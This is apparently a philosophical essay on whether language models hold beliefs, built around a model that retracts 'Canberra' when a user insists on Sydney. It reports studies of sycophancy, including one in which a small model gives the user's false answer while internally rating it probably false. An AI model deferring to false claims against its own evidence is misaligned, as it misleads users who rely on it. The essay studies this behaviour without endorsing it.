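Competence is one of three requirements that Marchal and colleagues set for trusting an epistemic AI agent. Besides scoring well on factual questions, a competent agent should distinguish established facts from inferences, opinions and speculation, which current models often confuse. When it learns something new, it should also update the claims that depend on it. For example, after learning that Leo XIV is pope, it should reconsider what it says about the Catholic Church's views on some issues.

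Falsifiability means that others can find out whether the agent is wrong. The agent should be able to list its evidence, show how it weighed conflicting sources, and identify what would overturn its conclusion. The drug-guidance agent might cite the trial behind a recommendation and note that the recommendation does not apply to patients with kidney disease.

Epistemically virtuous behaviour includes telling the truth, admitting the limits of one's knowledge and revising one's views. Marchal and colleagues hold that an agent that reliably behaves this way does the same job as a virtuous person, whatever its internal states. This is hard to reconcile with their falsifiability requirement, under which the agent's account of its reasoning must be faithful and not just plausible. Behaviour alone may not show whether the account is faithful, and they accept that meeting the requirement depends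 on advances in interpreting models' internal workings.

They also concede that today's agents are not truth-seeking. In their view, agents do not question their own representations or look for evidence against them unprompted, and pursue accuracy mainly because they are rewarded for it. This is a large concession to Quattrociocchi and colleagues, because the narrow sense of "epistemic agent" requires testing and revising one's beliefs. But an agent that pursues accuracy for a reward is still pursuing it, just as a scientist who checks every citation only because a reviewer might do so has still checked them.

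### A fact stated, retracted and stated again

Suppose a user asks a model for the capital of Australia and it answers Canberra. The user insists it is Sydney, and the model apologises and changes its answer. The next day, in a new conversation, it answers Canberra again. What, if anything, does the model believe about the capital?

Models do sometimes give way like this. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models changed their answers 4 to 11% of the time after "Are you sure?" and 15 to 34% of the time after a user asserted something false. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, studied which part of a user's message changes a model's answer, mostly in small open models. Asking again or agreeing almost never corrected a wrong answer. Saying only that the answer was wrong made the model less likely to keep it, but did not steer the model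 towards the right one. Suggesting a specific alternative did steer the model, whether the alternative was right or wrong.

Tran collected 81 wrong answers that the model Qwen2.5-7B had repeated when asked a second time. Starting a new conversation corrected none of them, while telling the model the right answer corrected between 75 and 95%, depending on the wording. So a model's usual answer can be stable across conversations and still be easy to change within one.

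Saying Canberra again the next day is not in itself a sign that the model has no belief. Suppose it is 90% confident, and users dispute 20% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. After an objection, its confidence should fall to

0.9 × 0.2 / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) ≈ 69%

The model should become less sure but still say Canberra. The new conversation does not include the objection, so the model's confidence should return to 90%. On these figures, the retraction is harder to explain than the restatement.

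### Belief as an internal representation

On one major theory, a belief is an internal state that represents something and plays the right role in thought and action. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) cites an estimate that most philosophers of mind accept some version of this theory. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) adapt it to language models in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*. A state can meet their four conditions (accuracy, coherence, uniformity across subjects, and use) to varying degrees.

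Herrmann and Levinstein look inside the model partly because a standard way of finding out what people believe doesn't work on models. You can ask a person to choose between a dollar if it rains and a dollar if it snows, but a model can't receive the dollar and may not want it. But researchers can change a model's internal representations, as they did with Othello-GPT. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model advising someone whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out in the rain. If researchers push its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, the model should switch its advice to the newspaper.

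In the Canberra case, the model changed its mind if the relevant state changed along with its answer when it apologised. If only the answer changed, the model resembled someone who agrees to end an argument. Agolli usefully distinguishes between information a system contains, information it uses in keeping or dropping a conclusion, and information available to its self-assessment. A model might still contain the fact about Canberra after retracting it, and even use it in a later task, while judging that its first answer was unjustified.

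Tran's measurements of Qwen2.5-7B suggest that it sometimes agrees without being convinced. When a user talked it out of a correct answer, the probability it assigned to its own answer being true fell by 0.85 on average, so it apparently gave the user's answer while rating that answer as probably false. The confidence it stated in words fell as the conversation went on, even when its accuracy was steady or improving, while the probability of its wording often rose. A probe trained on its first answers gave higher readings both when the model kept a wrong answer and when it switched to the right one. Tran concludes that these measures cannot all be estimates of one underlying confidence. This makes it harder to identify the model's belief with a single internal state, at least in a model this small.

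### Belief as a pattern of dispositions

On a dispositional theory, believing that Canberra is the capital of Australia means tending to act and reason as if it is. A believer will answer "Canberra" in a quiz, look there for the parliament building, and conclude that a minister flying to the capital is not going to Sydney. No particular internal state has to correspond to the belief.

This theory suggests a follow-up test. After the model has agreed that the capital is Sydney, the user could ask it to book a trip to the Australian parliament. If it books a flight to Canberra, it has retracted the sentence but kept most of the pattern. If it books one to Sydney, more of the pattern has changed, at least for that conversation.

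People also deny things they believe when they are under pressure. A witness who denies a fact at gunpoint still believes it, because a threat is an unusual condition and the belief shows in ordinary ones. A user's disagreement is less clearly an unusual condition for a chatbot. If developers have trained a model to please people, giving in to users may be one of its ordinary dispositions. A dispositionalist could then say that the model partly believes that Canberra is the capital, and describe when it does and does not act on that belief.

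*AI Wellbeing* distinguishes narrow versions of this theory from wide ones, which also require conscious experience, such as feeling surprised to learn that one was wrong. It concludes that language agents, which use a language model to plan and act, have beliefs on all viable narrow versions. On the wide versions, no booking test would be enough to show that an agent has beliefs.

### Belief as what best explains behaviour

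Interpretationists hold that a system has the beliefs whose attribution best explains and predicts its behavior. In the Canberra case, we might attribute a belief about the capital together with a desire to please. This explains all three answers, but perhaps too easily. One could make almost any attributed belief fit the behavior by adding a convenient desire, so the attribution also has to predict something new.

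Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, devised a test of this kind. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: patients who might have kidney disease, players who might be the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and social science experiments with results to predict. For each case they put 16 questions, including requests for a probability, bets, and decisions such as whether to test the patient. They then inferred a single number z, between 0 and 1, from some of the answers and used it to predict others. For yes-or-no decisions, the formula was

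ln(p/(1 − p)) = α + β ln(z/(1 − z))

where p is the probability of a yes, and α and β are constants for each question. If z is 0.8 and α is 0, the model should say yes 94% of the time when β is 2 but only 67% of the time when β is 0.5. A high β means that the model acts consistently on its inferred belief.

For the most capable models, the predictions ranked cases correctly roughly 80 to 95% of the time. Adding a second hidden number did not detectably improve them. The formula also predicted well in an area that Smolin and Wilder had left out when fitting it. Less capable models were much harder to predict, which is consistent with the disorder Tran found in smaller models.

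This is good evidence that attributing beliefs to the best models helps predict their behavior, at least when nobody is pressing them to change their answers. Whether it shows that they have beliefs depends on the theory of belief. A hospital's risk calculator would also pass the test, though only for kidney disease, if its programmer had derived all 16 answers from one score. *AI Wellbeing* notes that some pure versions of interpretationism may attribute beliefs even to thermometers, and that other versions add background conditions to avoid this.

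The test is also relevant to a dispute about how to measure a model's degree of belief. Millière and Buckner describe work by Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street, who consider all the main methods unreliable. Stated confidence varies because text generation is random, agreement between repeated answers depends on the temperature setting, and the probability of a string of tokens is not the probability of a claim. Smolin and Wilder avoid some of these problems by treating each answer as a noisy measurement and checking whether the measurements fit together. They found that the probabilities that capable models stated were fairly good measurements in this sense.

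Researchers who study understanding also disagree about whether success is evidence of an ability or all there is to it. In *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026) compare two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls. One looks up past measurements and gets 83% of a test right. The other calculates d = ½gt² and gets 76%, because it ignores air resistance. For a fall of 2.5 seconds, the formula gives about 31 metres, while a table with entries only for whole seconds gives no answer. The lookup program understands falling objects better if understanding consists in test performance, but the formula program does if understanding depends on internal structure. Interpretationists about belief lean towards the first view, and representationalists towards the second.

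### Cappelen and Dever on full cognition

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to settle on a theory first. In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue that ChatGPT is a complete linguistic and cognitive agent on a par with people. They start from the observation that it understands and answers questions. They argue that anything that reliably answers questions on a topic knows things about it, and that whatever knows something also believes it. They add that answering is an action, and that actions involve intentions, which in turn involve goals.

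If we accept the observation that ChatGPT answers questions, the conclusion is hard to avoid, so sceptics will reject the observation and say that ChatGPT only produces text that serves as an answer. Cappelen and Dever reply that we don't need to examine other people's brains or adopt a theory of mind to recognise that they answer questions, and see no reason to demand more of a machine. They also don't think strange mistakes show that ChatGPT has no mind, since children invent things and wander off mid-conversation, and nobody doubts that they have beliefs.

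Cappelen and Dever observe that ChatGPT corrects itself. If it names the wrong author for the philosophy book *The Varieties of Reference* and a user supplies the right one, it admits the mistake and updates its answer. But a model that accepts a user's false claim that Sydney is Australia's capital behaves in much the same way. To know whether a model is correcting itself or just deferring to the user, we would have to compare its responses to true and false corrections. Cappelen and Dever could answer that people who defer to others also have beliefs. That is true, but it doesn't show that the model was correcting a mistake.

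### Role play and responsibility

The computer scientist Murray Shanahan has argued that a bare language model does not really know anything because it only predicts sequences. Herrmann and Levinstein reject this argument as another case of the redescription fallacy. Shanahan has also suggested thinking of a chatbot as playing a role, so that everyday words such as "believes" apply to the character. His example is a game of twenty questions in which the chatbot claims to have thought of an object. The character has an object in mind but the network has not selected one, so if the user regenerates the final answer, the chatbot may name a different object that fits all its earlier replies.

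In the Canberra case, the character is an obliging assistant whom the user persuades. The next conversation is a new performance, so the assistant starts again with the right answer. This account describes the behaviour well but doesn't explain where the right answer comes from. An actor can play a doctor without knowing medicine because the playwright has researched it. A model writes its own lines, so the character can say that Canberra is the capital only if the network contains that information.

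Other philosophers focus less on what happens inside the model than on who is responsible for what it says. On one view of assertion, a person who makes a claim takes responsibility for its truth and should defend or withdraw it when someone objects. The model in our example withdraws its claim but repeats it to the next user without mentioning the objection, and nobody can hold it to either answer. Marchal and colleagues cite Ori Freiman, Boaz Miller and Elizabeth Fricker among the scholars who doubt that AI systems have justified beliefs and communicative intentions as people do.

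A model that isn't responsible for what it says could still have beliefs, since a person can believe something without saying it. A company could also bear the responsibility. Marchal and colleagues propose digital credentials that would identify an agent's developer or owner and the version of the model it runs on, along with ways to seek redress for errors. These measures, like those Cabitza and Colombo recommend, would make someone answerable without settling whether the model asserts anything.

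### The network, the character and the agent with memory

It matters which system we are asking about. Chen, Grimm and colleagues distinguish between a type of system, such as language models in general; a particular trained model; a trained model with tools or other resources; and a larger unit that may include a person. For the Canberra case, we also need to distinguish the character and the individual conversation.

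| Possible believer | What happens to the belief about Canberra |
|---|---|
| Trained network | It remains the usual answer, because the weights do not change |
| Character | An obliging assistant drops it, while a stubborn teacher might keep it |
| One conversation | The model drops it when the user objects, and the next conversation starts afresh |
| Agent with memory | It stays dropped if the agent saves the "correction" and reads it the next day |

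Two agents that run on the same network but have different saved notes could name different capitals for the same country at the same moment. If they have beliefs, those beliefs can't all belong to the network. But the notes do nothing until the network reads them, which is a reason to attribute the beliefs to the network and notes together.

Smolin and Wilder let a model reason about a case, made several copies that continued from the same point, and compared the beliefs they inferred from each copy's answers. The inferred beliefs changed meaningfully as the model reasoned. It can therefore be useful to say that one run of a model believes something that the underlying network would not say in a new run.

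### Degrees of agency

Millière and Buckner report two accounts on which agency requires less than a human mind. The philosopher Patrick Butlin counts a system as an agent if it can learn which outputs help it reach a goal over several steps, as many systems built on language models arguably can. Desires require more, including a coherent set of goals acquired through learning, and most of these systems get their goals from designers. Leonard Dung treats agency as having several dimensions rather than as a single property. A model may pursue goals quite well but have little autonomy, because it waits for a prompt, and little direct effect on the physical world.

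These dimensions help to explain why arguments about "the model" go wrong. The same network has much more autonomy in an agent that searches for drug trials all night than in a chatbot that answers questions. Epistemic agency in the narrow sense also seems to vary within one system. A coding agent may abandon a wrong assumption as soon as a test fails, but also abandon a correct answer about Australia because a user objects.

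A system can also be much more of an epistemic agent in the broad sense than in the narrow one. If the drug-guidance agent rewrote its pages whenever someone sent it a confident message, it would strongly influence what doctors believed but have very little ability to test those beliefs. It would still be an epistemic agent under Marchal and colleagues' definition, but it would fail their requirements for trust.
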